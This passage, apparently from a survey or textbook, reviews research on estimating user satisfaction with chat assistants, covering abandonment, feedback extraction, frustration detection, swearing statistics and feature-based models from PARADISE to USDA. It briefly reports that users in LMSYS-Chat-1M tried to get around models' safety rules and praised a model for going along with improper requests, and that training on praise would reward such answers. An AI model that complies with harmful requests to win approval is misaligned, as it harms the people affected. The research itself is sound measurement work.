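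Results pages with AI-written answers make good abandonment a larger issue. In a Microsoft study, *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges watched video recordings of search sessions and decided whether each query had succeeded. They considered 1,008 of 1,895 abandoned queries (53.2%) successful and 6.5% of clicked queries unsuccessful. Treating abandonment as failure would therefore have misclassified just over half of the abandoned queries in this sample. The researchers deliberately included extra mobile and multi-query sessions, which are harder to interpret, so neither figure is a base rate for search in general.

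Their model tries to distinguish the two kinds of abandonment using behaviour on the page. It treats a reasonable amount of attention to the results as a sign of success if the user doesn't scroll down immediately, scan far down the page or rephrase the query in a way that suggests they are struggling. No signal is enough by itself, because a user who stays on the page for a long time may be reading the answer or failing to find one. On abandoned queries, the model had a balanced accuracy of 0.68. An older rule for abandonment had 0.45, which is worse than guessing. For whole sessions, averaging the predictions for individual queries agreed with the judges better than checking only whether the last query had succeeded.

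Abandonment is even less informative in a chat log. A search engine can separate users who clicked a result from those who didn't, but nearly every conversation with an assistant ends with an answer that gets no reply. The spreadsheet conversation ended when the second formula worked, but the log would have ended the same way if the user had lost patience. A classifier has to use context, such as whether the user copied the answer or had complained just before leaving.

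### How often dissatisfaction leaves a trace

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study said which answers had dissatisfied them, so the data also show how many of those answers led to anything a classifier could detect in the text.

| What the user did next | Share of reactions |
|---|---|
| Spelled out the request, its context, or the wanted format or tone | 38.4% |
| Made no attempt to fix the problem | 34.4% |
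| Pointed out an error, supplied a correction or asked for confirmation | 15.3% |
| Repeated the prompt or asked for more | 9.4% |
| Changed or split up the task | 2.5% |

In about a third of cases, the user wrote nothing to address the problem, and some ended the conversation. The share rises to 47% if each user counts equally, because people who reported only a few bad answers were more likely to leave them unaddressed. A classifier that relies on written attempts at repair would miss these cases, however accurately it detected such attempts.

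Many of the remaining cases would be hard to recognise because the most common reaction was to give more detail, which satisfied users also do when developing an idea. Only 15% pointed out an error or questioned the answer, and 9% retried. This may partly explain why Saito and colleagues found the user's next message so little help in recent ChatGPT conversations.

Reactions also differ with users' self-rated knowledge of language models. Users who rated their knowledge as low repeated prompts or asked for more in 14.5% of reactions, compared with 6.1% among those who rated it high. These novices were also more likely to do nothing (39% against 31%), while the self-rated experts pointed out errors about three times as often. Counting retries would therefore pick up relatively more of the novices' dissatisfaction, and counting corrections would pick up relatively more of the experts'.

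These shares are early evidence about one generation of ChatGPT. Participants had to remember the episode, and a mild disappointment that they did nothing about is easy to forget, so the true share of silent cases may be larger. The figures for how often users resolved the problem are less reliable. Kim and colleagues write that users tried something in 66% of cases and succeeded in 58% of those, which would be 38% of all cases, but they give the total as 28%.

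### Conversation length

The number of turns is the easiest cue to extract, but like abandonment, it is ambiguous because it depends on when the user decides to stop. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes a model of search behaviour in which people stop issuing queries once they are satisfied or reach their frustration threshold. A two-turn chat could come from a user who quickly got what they needed or one who quickly gave up, and a long chat could come from a user who was interested or confused.

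Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) found in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* that longer conversations received lower ratings on average. Their participants held about 2,100 conversations with an assistant on a wide range of tasks and rated each from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied". The expected rating fell by about 0.08 points on the five-point scale with each additional turn. The drop was 0.12 per turn for information seeking and 0.11 for troubleshooting, but length had no significant linear effect for creative work and brainstorming. A small sample doesn't fully explain this, because there were 176 creative conversations and only 142 about information seeking, though there may be a weaker effect that the data were too few to reveal. A classifier that penalises length in all types of conversation would risk marking down good brainstorming sessions.

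### The path of a dialogue

Length is one of several signals that Gooding and Grefenstette, who work at Google DeepMind, combine in a method called TRACE. They convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The conversation then becomes a path through this space, and TRACE measures the path's shape. With $U_i$ for the user's message in turn $i$, $A_i$ for the assistant's answer, and $d$ for the cosine distance between two embeddings (0 if they point in the same direction), some of the signals are:

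| Signal | Computation | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial response distance | $d(A_1, U_1)$ | High if the first answer is off topic |
| User self-consistency | Average of $d(U_i, U_{i-1})$ | Low if the user keeps asking about the same thing |
| Trend in model relevance | Slope of $d(A_i, U_i)$ over the turns | Positive if answers drift away from the requests |
| Maximum model self-similarity | Largest $1 - d(A_i, A_j)$ | High if the assistant repeats itself |

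Other features are based on comparing messages with a goal the participant had written down, or on the time between turns. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicts a rating from all of these features.

To test TRACE, Gooding and Grefenstette formed 5,423 pairs of conversations with different ratings and asked which one had the higher rating, so guessing would be right half the time. They trained and tested on different users. TRACE picked correctly in 68.2% of pairs and an LLM judge that read the whole transcript did so in 70.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Combining the two raised accuracy to 80.2%. Their answers differed on 38.7% of pairs, which left many errors for the combination to correct. TRACE did better than the judge on creative tasks (74.4% against 67.5%) and worse on accessibility support, where the researchers think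 users are more explicit about their satisfaction.

This is good evidence that the course of a conversation adds something to an LLM judge's reading of it, but weaker evidence that a classifier can do without the text. TRACE doesn't receive the words directly, but its embeddings are computed from them. The comparison also favoured TRACE in two ways. Its random forest learned from ratings in this dataset, while the judge had only a prompt that the researchers refined by trial and error. TRACE also had access to timing and to the users' stated goals, which most logs don't contain. The 68% measures ranking, so it doesn't show how many dissatisfied users TRACE would find at a given threshold.

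Rephrasing is a more useful cue when combined with the relevance of the answers. In the interaction that Gooding and Grefenstette rank highest, which they call mismatched effort, satisfaction falls sharply when users keep their messages consistent while the answers become less relevant. For example, a user asks for the March total three times in similar words. The assistant first returns a formula, then an explanation of pivot tables, then general advice on organising data, at distances of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.50 from the requests. The user's messages stay close together and the relevance trend is +0.15 per turn. Another user asks for the March, April and May totals in messages that are just as consistent, but gets a suitable formula each time, so the trend is flat. Together, the two signals distinguish a repeated request from a series of similar ones, which message similarity alone could not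 do. They would not detect an assistant that returned the same faulty formula three times, because each answer would stay on topic, though the measure of repeated answers might.

Gooding and Grefenstette measure the size of the interaction as the gap between the highest and lowest points of a fitted surface, which is 12.03 for this pair. That size is unrealistic because two ratings on a five-point scale can differ by at most 4. The surface must take extreme values where there were few or no conversations to constrain it. The direction of the interaction is more credible because it agrees with the simpler analyses, in which ratings were lower when users' consecutive messages were more alike and when answers drifted away from the requests. Among the listed effects of repetition, the strongest was for assistants that gave nearly the same answer twice.

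### Mouse and eye movements

Messages and timestamps do not show what a user does while reading. For search, *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (2021) argues that cursor movements are a low-cost way to distinguish good abandonment from bad. They would be especially useful in chat, where they could provide evidence about the final answer and about users who never complain.

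In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) had 59 paid online workers question chat assistants on topics the workers chose. The workers asked at least three questions about each topic and either scored single answers or compared answers from two language models side by side. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and a webcam-based estimate of where the worker was looking. The researchers then trained a random forest to predict which of two answers a worker preferred, using features such as how far down each answer the worker had read and for how long.

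Models that used only the text were about 55% accurate. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Mouse data mattered more, since accuracy fell to 61% without it and only to 63% without gaze data. This seems to be because people have to move the pointer into the text to scroll through long answers, so it follows their eyes. They can read short answers without touching the mouse, which makes gaze data more useful there.

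The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the model. With the full set of features, the model reached 61%, still above the text-only models.

A user who prefers one of two answers is also not necessarily satisfied, because they may dislike both. A user may read an answer to the end because it is good, or because the useful part is hard to find. The workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and rate every answer before asking the next question, so these recordings cannot show how the mouse moves when a user is about to give up and leave.

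## Complaints, corrections, frustration and thanks in users' messages

Some users comment on an answer in their messages. A comment such as "You forgot the dates" is easier to interpret than a closed window or a click on the regenerate button because it identifies the fault. A reply-aware classifier that uses these comments has to distinguish them from ordinary requests and determine what each one implies about the previous answer.

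### Finding feedback and classifying it

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* defines feedback as any part of a user's message that refers to the assistant's last answer. If a user writes, "Thanks, that works. Now do the same for April", the first sentence is feedback and the second is a new request, so a single label for the whole message would mix the two. The researchers therefore prompt a language model to copy the exact words that contain feedback, called the span, and then assign the span to one of five categories. A short program checks that the copied words occur in one of the user's messages and that the category is valid, and discards anything that fails.

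To see how common each category is, one of the researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and dropped those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223 conversations, 77 contained feedback, with 101 pieces of feedback in total.

| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
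| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Praises or thanks the assistant | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The examples for rephrasing and correcting are nearly the same, so unsurprisingly people sometimes disagree about the category. When a second annotator relabelled part of the sample, the two annotators agreed on whether there was feedback with a Cohen's kappa (a chance-corrected measure of agreement between two raters) of 0.65. Where both found feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time. Requests for clarification are a doubtful sign of dissatisfaction. The researchers count them as negative but also think they suggest the answer was on the right track. A classifier that labelled all four negative categories as DSAT would treat "Are you sure?" and "That's incorrect" alike.

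Automatic extraction was much less accurate. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, returned 134 spans, of which 58 matched the manual annotation (43% precision, 58% recall). Only 38 of those also had the right category. The model never confused praise with a complaint, which would have been the worst error for a satisfaction label. Some of its false positives were debatable. One user asked how the assistant worked and then wrote, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, while the annotator had read it as a new question.

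When the researchers removed the list of categories and asked Mixtral for any text that revealed the user's satisfaction, it returned 693 spans, none of which matched the annotation. It often copied the user's original request, which came before the answer and so cannot be a reaction to it. Asking for a confidence level didn't help either, because the model rated its confidence 5 out of 5 in more than 96% of cases.

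Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, including a random sample of 34 from WildChat, a collection of logs from people who shared them in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. In that sample, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, used GPT-4o to look for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in WildChat and found them in 12.8% of its multi-turn conversations.

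GPT-4o probably missed some feedback, but misses alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Liu and colleagues define negative feedback broadly. They count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" because it implies that the first plot lacked something, but the user may have liked the plot and wanted to finish it. A high rate of negative feedback therefore partly reflects how much people refine their requests, so a developer could not read it as a rate of dissatisfaction.

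Feedback is also harder to extract from long conversations. On Liu and colleagues' fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini with the earlier prompt had a precision of 76% and a recall of 27%. A new prompt with worked examples raised recall to 36% but lowered precision to 61%, so a team using either prompt to count feedback would miss most of it.

### How well GPT-4 recognises satisfaction signals

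*WildFeedback* adapts the satisfaction patterns of Lin and colleagues into nine signs of satisfaction, such as praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as pointing out a factual error. GPT-4o checks each user message for all 18. To test GPT-4o, four experts labelled more than 500 utterances from 50 conversations, with at least two experts on each conversation, then settled their disagreements through discussion.

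| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Kappa, GPT-4 and experts | Kappa between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 91.7% | 73.2% | 73.6% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| DSAT | 81.8% | 83.3% | 48.4% | 0.50 | 0.54 |

GPT-4's accuracy for SAT is higher than its precision and recall because most messages contain no sign of satisfaction, and accuracy counts the ones it correctly leaves unlabeled. The published figures fit a sample in which about 16% of messages had a SAT signal. In 500 messages, that would be 78. GPT-4 would find 57 of them, miss 21 and wrongly flag 21 other messages. It would be correct on 458 messages, or 92%, but 401 of those have no SAT signal.

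For DSAT, the same calculation gives 149 messages with a signal. GPT-4 finds 72 of them, misses 77, and raises 14 false alarms. A developer could trust most of the complaints it flags but would see only about half of all complaints. GPT-4 would count the correct number of SAT messages, 78, but only 86 DSAT messages instead of 149. A team that compared the two totals would conclude that users were happier than the experts thought.

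These results may not apply to typical conversations. The checked conversations averaged more than 10 utterances, compared with about 4 in the whole collection, and GPT-4 must have flagged about 17% of their utterances as dissatisfied (DSAT), compared with 4% overall. Precision is probably lower in typical conversations, because complaints are rarer there and false alarms make up a larger share of the flags.

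The experts also judged only the text, so dissatisfied users who wrote nothing about it don't count as misses here. Kim and colleagues found many such users, so GPT-4 would probably detect well under 48% of all dissatisfied users.

Half of the DSAT signals that the experts labelled were requests for a revision, 19% pointed out factual errors, and only 10% expressed annoyance, anger or other open displeasure. Praise was the most common SAT signal at 30%, but another 18% were labelled "getting there", meaning that the user acknowledges progress but is not yet fully satisfied. Whether such a message should count as SAT depends on what the developer wants to measure.

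### Detecting frustration

Frustration is narrower than dissatisfaction. People feel frustrated when an obstacle keeps them from something they need, but a user who is dissatisfied with a formula can ask for a better one without being frustrated. Companies with customer-service bots want to detect frustration during the conversation so that they can transfer the user to a person.

Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, compared several frustration detectors at Telepathy Labs, a Zürich company whose system books appointments and routes people to the right department. They used 555 real conversations from one week, all from two stages of the dialogue that are prone to frustration. Three in-house experts labelled each conversation as frustrated or not. Their agreement was only moderate (Fleiss' kappa 0.48), and the team resolved the disagreements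 by hand. About a third of the conversations were finally labelled "frustrated". The table gives the results for that label.

| Detector | Input | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | User's message | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| General emotion model | Last user message | 88% | 4% | 7% |
| Emotion model trained on task dialogues | Last user message | 45% | 52% | 48% |
| Sentiment model | Last user message | 51% | 58% | 54% |
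| Sentiment model | Whole conversation | 34% | 92% | 50% |
| Hand-built conversation features | Whole conversation | 78% | 46% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | Whole conversation | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, two examples | Whole conversation | 92% | 66% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, two examples | Whole conversation | 75% | 96% | 84% |

The keyword list the company was using consisted mainly of swear words, insults and words for negative emotions. Its rounded scores are consistent with catching only one conversation out of about 180. Users of this system wrote an average of 3.1 tokens (words or parts of words) per turn, compared with 10.6 in EmoWOZ, an academic dataset of task dialogues recorded under controlled conditions. Real users tended to express frustration by repeating themselves, or it was apparent from what had gone wrong. In one conversation, the user could come only after 6 p.m. because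 of work, and the system offered the next available slot anyway. A reader can see the problem there even if the user's reply contains no negative words.

The sentiment model did worse when it was given the whole conversation. It flagged nearly everything, and its precision of 34% is about what random flagging would achieve. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues found that the system's own apologies could dominate the sentiment of a conversation, so the model's scores partly reflected the system's politeness.

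Most of GPT-4o's advantage over the sentiment model came from seeing the whole conversation. With only the last user message and no examples, its macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the frustrated and unfrustrated classes, was 0.67, barely above the sentiment model's 0.65. With the whole conversation, it was 0.86. Adding two examples to the prompt reduced false alarms, but GPT-4o then missed a third of the frustrated users. A company that wants to help unhappy callers would probably prefer the version without examples and accept the unnecessary transfers.

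All the detectors had trouble with long negotiations over a time slot. A user who answers "no" to one suggestion after another may be calm, but the repeated refusals look like frustration. The language models also did poorly on conversations of up to three turns, where they had little context.

The comparison is convincing evidence that keyword lists and sentiment models perform worse than GPT-4o, because the gap is too large for noise in the labels to explain. It is weaker evidence of how well GPT-4o detects what callers felt, because the labels came from third parties rather than the callers. The prompt also described common cues of frustration. If the experts' guidelines described similar cues, some of the agreement between GPT-4o and the experts comes from a shared definition of frustration.

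### Sarcasm, anger and good manners

Sarcasm is a particular problem for detectors that rely on vocabulary. A word list that treats "great" as praise would also count "Great, another formula that ignores the dates" as praise. A language model that is also given the faulty formula should be more likely to classify the message correctly.

Anger at the situation causes the opposite error. The keyword list would mark a conversation as frustrated if a traveller opened it with "My damn flight is cancelled again, find me another one", even though the assistant hasn't done anything yet. *WildFeedback* reduces the problem by asking GPT-4o to judge each message as a response to the assistant's previous answer, which rules out anger in an opening message. A conversation in which the traveller keeps swearing at the airline while the assistant handles the rebooking well is harder to classify correctly.

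Thanks are an ambiguous sign of satisfaction because many people give them out of habit. In a December 2024 survey by the publisher Future, 67% of American and 71% of British AI users described themselves as polite to AI, according to TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* Of the polite Americans, 82% said they were polite because it is nice, and the other 18% said it was a precaution against a robot uprising. Neither reason depends on the quality of the answer. Most of those who weren't polite wanted to keep their requests short, so a lack of thanks isn't much evidence of dissatisfaction either.

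Thanks are informative only to the extent that users give them more often after good answers than after bad ones. Suppose a habitually polite user ends 80% of satisfying conversations with thanks and 60% of dissatisfying ones. Thanks from this user multiply the odds of satisfaction by only 1.33. If another user thanks the assistant in 20% of satisfying conversations and 2% of dissatisfying ones, thanks multiply the odds by 10. A classifier that treats every "thank you" alike will overestimate the satisfaction of habitually polite users.

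Users who sometimes swear at chatbots can also be satisfied with them. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports a survey by Tidio, which sells customer-service chatbots, in which nearly 70% of respondents admitted to having sworn at a chatbot and 75% were satisfied with their most recent interaction. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least about 45% had sworn at a chatbot and were satisfied the last time they used one. The questions cover different periods, so this doesn't show that people swear in conversations they are happy with, but it suggests that a tendency to swear is a poor guide to someone's general satisfaction.

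### Who swears at chatbots

Several news stories in November 2026 said that a third of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted their chatbot. The figure comes from Searchable's report *How mean are Americans to AI chatbots?*, which TechRadar's *Swearing at ChatGPT or Claude?* summarises. According to CNews' *Каждый третй пользователь из США ругает и оскорбляет нейросети* (2026), Searchable is a British company that analyses how visible brands are in AI answers. It examined 8 million messages that volunteers had sent to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other services between September 2025 and September 2026. The 33% is far below Tidio's 70%, but Searchable counted words in a year of logs, while Tidio asked people whether they had ever done it.

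KPQ's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* quotes the report as finding that only 19.1 of every 10,000 words people wrote were derogatory. The rate was 22 for men and 16.5 for women, and 21.7 for people aged 35 to 44 and 13.3 for those aged 18 to 24. A frustration detector based on swear words would therefore tend to find more frustration among men and the middle-aged, even if everyone were equally frustrated.

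The most common triggers for abusive messages were the chatbot not doing what the user had asked (19%), giving a wrong answer (18%) or misunderstanding the request (15%). Another 8% of abusive messages came straight after the chatbot had refused a request or lectured the user about safety rules. At least 40% had other triggers, which could include anger at something outside the conversation. So swearing at a chatbot is often a sign of dissatisfaction with the answer, but these figures don't allow a precise estimate of how often.

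When users complained without swearing, the chatbot fixed the problem in its next reply 35% of the time, compared with 24% when they swore. This may be because people are probably more likely to swear when a problem is difficult or when several attempts have already failed, though news coverage presented the difference as a reason to be polite. If swearing tends to accompany problems that the chatbot fails to fix, a classifier can use it as evidence of a bad conversation, whether or not swearing makes the next reply worse.

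### The dispute over how informative feedback is

Liu and colleagues call user feedback a noisy learning signal. They want to train better models, so some of what they count as noise is harmless, or even useful, for estimating satisfaction.

The researchers compared prompts that led to praise, prompts that led to complaints, and random prompts, taking 1,000 of each from LMSYS-Chat-1M and from WildChat. An automatic scorer rated the prompts that drew praise as slightly more toxic in both collections. When the researchers read some of the conversations, they found users praising the model for going along with improper requests. The prompts that drew praise were slightly lower in quality than average in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many users were trying to get around the model's safety rules, but had the highest average quality in WildChat. The researchers' general description of these prompts as slightly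 lower in quality is therefore true only of LMSYS-Chat-1M. GPT-4o-mini sorted the prompts into groups and often mislabels feedback, so the real differences could be larger or smaller.

A user who thanks the assistant for dangerous instructions is satisfied, so the praise is a correct label for a satisfaction classifier. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would therefore reward some harmful answers.

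They also tested whether complaints help a model write a better answer. GPT-4o-mini answered each request twice, once from scratch and once after seeing the original answer and the user's complaint. A reward model then compared the two answers. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, it preferred the answer that used the complaint in 48% of cases when it could see the complaint, which is no better than chance, and in 19% when it could not. Training on answers that took complaints into account improved results on a benchmark of short questions but not on one with longer and more complex requests.

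Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful and the evaluation is biased against it. They took 1,000 real complaints and asked two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, to revise the answer with and without seeing the complaint. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged whether each revision resolved the issue the user raised. In a separate comparison, it chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

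The researchers repeated the experiment with synthetic errors, for which they knew the right answer. They had a model insert one mistake into a good answer, such as telling the user to import the wrong programming library, and then write the complaint a user might send.

| Data and model | Issue resolved without feedback | Issue resolved with feedback | Judge prefers feedback version, all cases | Judge prefers it when it alone resolved the issue |
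|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, large | 70% | 89% | 33% | 34% |
| Real, small | 26% | 53% | 35% | 54% |
| Synthetic, large | 86% | 96% | 27% | 55% |
| Synthetic, small | 49% | 81% | 51% | 81% |

Their main evidence is in the last column. In 215 real conversations, only the large model's feedback version had resolved the issue, yet the judge chose it just 34% of the time. For the small model, the judge chose the feedback version in 54% of 274 such conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge favors improvements in style. They found that models revising without feedback tend to polish the wording and layout, while models with feedback more often correct the content. Liu and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation, since hiding the complaint from their reward model also made the feedback version score much worse. But their 48% came from a scorer that was given the complaint,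 so a hidden complaint can't explain all the disappointing results.

The study's weak point is how it measures whether an issue was resolved. The judge checks whether the revision does what the complaint asked. Only one of the two models had read the complaint, which gave it a large advantage whether or not the complaint was justified. If a user wrongly insists that a correct date is false, a revision that changes the date would count as a resolution. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is only an approximation on real data. When they compared it with human checks, kappa was 0.81 on the synthetic data but 0.24 on 63 real cases. Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases, if nearly all cases get the same label, but 0.24 is still little support for a measure that the real-data results depend on.

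Unreliable labels could produce much of the 34% even if the judge were unbiased. If the measure picked cases almost at random, the judge would choose the feedback version about as often in those cases as it does overall. This happened with the large model on real data, where the shares are 34% in those cases and 33% overall. On the synthetic data, where the measure closely matches people's judgments, the judge chose the feedback version in 27% of cases overall and in 55% of the cases that only the feedback version had resolved. So the judge does detect many corrections when there is clearly something to correct.

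The synthetic data are still good evidence that the judge overlooks errors, since it failed to choose the only corrected answer in 45% of the large model's cases. Another test suggests that this happens more often with errors the judge couldn't fix by itself. Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, again in cases where only the revision made with feedback was right. It chose correctly in 88% of the cases where it could fix the error without feedback, and in 72% of those where it needed the feedback. Satisfaction classifiers that are built on a language model and don't see the user's reply are therefore likely to miss some of the errors that the model would make itself, even though a user's complaint would reveal them.

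A judge that recognised every error would still miss many complaints. Before the experiment on real data, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed feedback that would not improve the answer for other people with the same question, which left only 48% by a model's count. One user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. That complaint may not help improve the recipe in general, but a satisfaction classifier should count it like any other, because the user didn't get the recipe they wanted.

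## Models trained on features, turn sequences and hidden states

A complaint, a retry and a long conversation can each suggest dissatisfaction, but a developer who wants a single score has to decide how much each one counts. Researchers can work this out from labelled conversations by describing each conversation in numbers and fitting a model that predicts the labels from those numbers. In PARADISE, from 1997, the numbers were a few counts. By the early 2020s they came from neural networks that processed the conversation turn by turn, and in 2026 BoRP took them from the hidden states of a large language model. PARADISE learns from users' own ratings, but later models have mostly learned from third-party labels.

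### PARADISE

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, wanted to compare spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone lines for train times. They assumed that users are satisfied when a system completes the task at little cost to them, and scored each dialogue as

$$\text{Score} = \alpha\, z(\kappa) - \big[\,w_1\, z(c_1) + \cdots + w_n\, z(c_n)\,\big].$$

In this formula, $\kappa$ measures task success and each $c_i$ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. The weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ set how much each counts. The function $z$ puts these measures on the same scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

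To measure success, researchers give each user a task with a known answer. For a train enquiry, the answer might be Turin, Milan, evening and 8 p.m. They then compare the details that the user and the system had settled on by the end with this key:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)},$$

where $P(A)$ is the share of details that match and $P(E)$ is the share that would match by chance. If the system mishears a city and the user corrects it, $\kappa$ doesn't change, but the extra utterances count as a cost.

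Users rate their satisfaction in a survey, and a linear regression finds the weights that best predict these ratings from success and costs. The formula can then score new dialogues without another survey.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 users of two timetable systems. They started with $\kappa$, the number of utterances and the number of repair utterances. The total number of utterances dropped out, partly because it was so closely correlated with repairs (0.91) that it added little. This left

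$$\text{Score} = 0.40\, z(\kappa) - 0.78\, z(\text{repairs}).$$

One of the imaginary users wants to go from Turin to Milan. The system mishears Turin as Trento, and sorting this out takes 10 utterances, but the user gets the right train, so $\kappa = 1$. Across all 16 users, $\kappa$ has an average of 0.747 and a standard deviation of 0.348, and repairs have an average of 18.53 and a standard deviation of 12.3. The score is therefore

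$$0.40 \times \frac{1 - 0.747}{0.348} - 0.78 \times \frac{10 - 18.53}{12.3} = 0.29 + 0.54 = 0.83.$$

The formula therefore predicts a satisfaction rating 0.83 standard deviations above average, or about 4.3 on the survey's scale, compared with the user's actual rating of 4.

The formula can also give a higher score to a system that fails more often. In the invented data, the first system had an average $\kappa$ of 0.83 and the second 0.66, but the first needed 27 repair utterances per dialogue and the second about 10. Because repairs have nearly twice the weight of success, the second system scored 0.44 and the first −0.44, though the difference was not statistically significant. The equation explains 92% of the variance in satisfaction, but the ratings are made up, so this figure only illustrates the calculation.

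Real users were harder to predict. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests of PARADISE on three working systems, for email, voice dialling and train schedules. When researchers fitted the weights on one system and applied them to another, the predictions were much better for the train system than for the dialling system. The method also couldn't distinguish between groups of users. Walker and colleagues had warned against applying one system's weights to another without checking.

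Open-ended chat has a more basic problem, because the log contains no answer key. Nobody assigned the user in the spreadsheet conversation a task, so $\kappa$ can't be calculated. Even with a key, $\kappa$ is the same for a slow local train as for an express. According to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), researchers now use PARADISE mostly as a baseline for newer methods.

### Features that don't need an answer key

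Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, replaced the key with features computable for any request to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. They added five new sets of features to usual ones such as the speech recogniser's confidence.

| Feature set | Computation |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Similarity of wording and recorded intent between one request and the next |
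| Cohesion | Words shared by request and answer, divided by all the different words in both |
| Requests Alexa couldn't fulfil | Phrases such as "sorry I don't know how to do that" in the answer |
| Topic diversity | Share of different intents in the session so far |
| Topic popularity | How often Alexa's users make this kind of request |

For example, if a user says "recommend a sci-fi movie", the answer "Here is a sci-fi movie" has a cohesion of 3/6, or 0.50, and "Here is a comedy movie" has a cohesion of 2/7, or 0.29.

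Three annotators listened to each turn and rated it from 1 to 5, using the user's next message as evidence. The researchers then trained several models on 30,500 turns from 26 domains, such as music and weather. The best was gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. Its predictions correlated with the annotators' ratings at about 0.79 in familiar domains and 0.67 in a new one.

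Topic popularity helped most with requests that needed only one turn, raising the correlation from 0.74 to 0.80. Popularity contains no information about how the conversation went. It presumably helps because Alexa handles common requests better, so a model that relies on it may underrate a rare request that succeeded. In the new domain, the search for apologies mattered most, and without it the correlation was only 0.50.

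Bodigutla and colleagues asked eight users to complete set goals and rate each answer. Over 950 turns, the users' ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the annotators' ratings. The model's correlation with annotators was 0.79, so its correlation with users would be about 0.79 × 0.76, or 0.60, if its errors in predicting annotators are unrelated to the annotators' errors in judging users. The real figure could be higher or lower, and eight people with assigned goals are a narrow sample of Alexa's users.

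The researchers also tried the running score that Ultes and colleagues had used for bus enquiries, in which each rating covers the whole interaction so far. Its correlation with users' running ratings was only 0.36, well below the correlation for the bus calls. Alexa users often switch from music to their calendar in one session, and annotators rarely agreed on where one goal ended and the next began.

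*Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019), a longer account of the same work, adds a conversation-level model trained on users' own ratings. Five novices and five experienced users gave 1,042 ratings, one at the end of each session. The model classified 68% of test conversations correctly as satisfactory or not, and 79% when its inputs included the average of the predicted turn scores. Scores learned from annotators can therefore help predict what users report. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the test set had only about 104 conversations, and the improvement amounts to about 11 of them. The data was also split randomly, so the same ten people were probably in both the training and test sets, and the result doesn't show how well the model would work for new users.

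### Sequences of dialogue acts

Features that count or average events mostly ignore their order, which can matter a great deal. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *User Satisfaction Estimation with Sequential Dialogue Act Modeling in Goal-oriented Conversational Systems*, show two conversations from JDDC, the Chinese e-commerce collection. Both end with the customer asking for a human agent, but one is labelled satisfied and the other dissatisfied. The customer's requests move naturally between topics in the satisfied conversation, while some requests recur in the dissatisfied one.

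Their model, USDA, therefore learns to predict satisfaction together with dialogue acts, which are labels for what each message does, such as requesting information, rejecting a suggestion or giving thanks. It has four stages:

1. BERT, a language model from 2018, converts each exchange between user and system into a vector. A second network adjusts each vector for the rest of the conversation.
2. A classifier assigns an act to each user message, taking into account which acts tend to follow one another.
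3. Two recurrent networks, which carry information forward from turn to turn, process the conversation in order. One follows the content and the other the acts.
4. The model gives more weight to the turns that seem most relevant, combines the two streams, and predicts "dissatisfied", "neutral" or "satisfied".

The last step combines a summary of the acts, $o_a$, with a summary of the content, $o_c$:

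$$o = g\,o_a + (1-g)\,o_c,$$

where each number in $g$ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the conversation. Acts had more influence in film recommendations, and content had more in the other three datasets. Where nobody has labelled the acts, USDA can instead sort messages into 20 clusters, which then do the same job.

Deng and colleagues also pretrained the network before training it on satisfaction labels. They altered satisfactory conversations by replacing answers, deleting exchanges or shuffling the order, and trained the network to detect the changes. This requires no further annotation and should teach the network what an inappropriate answer looks like.

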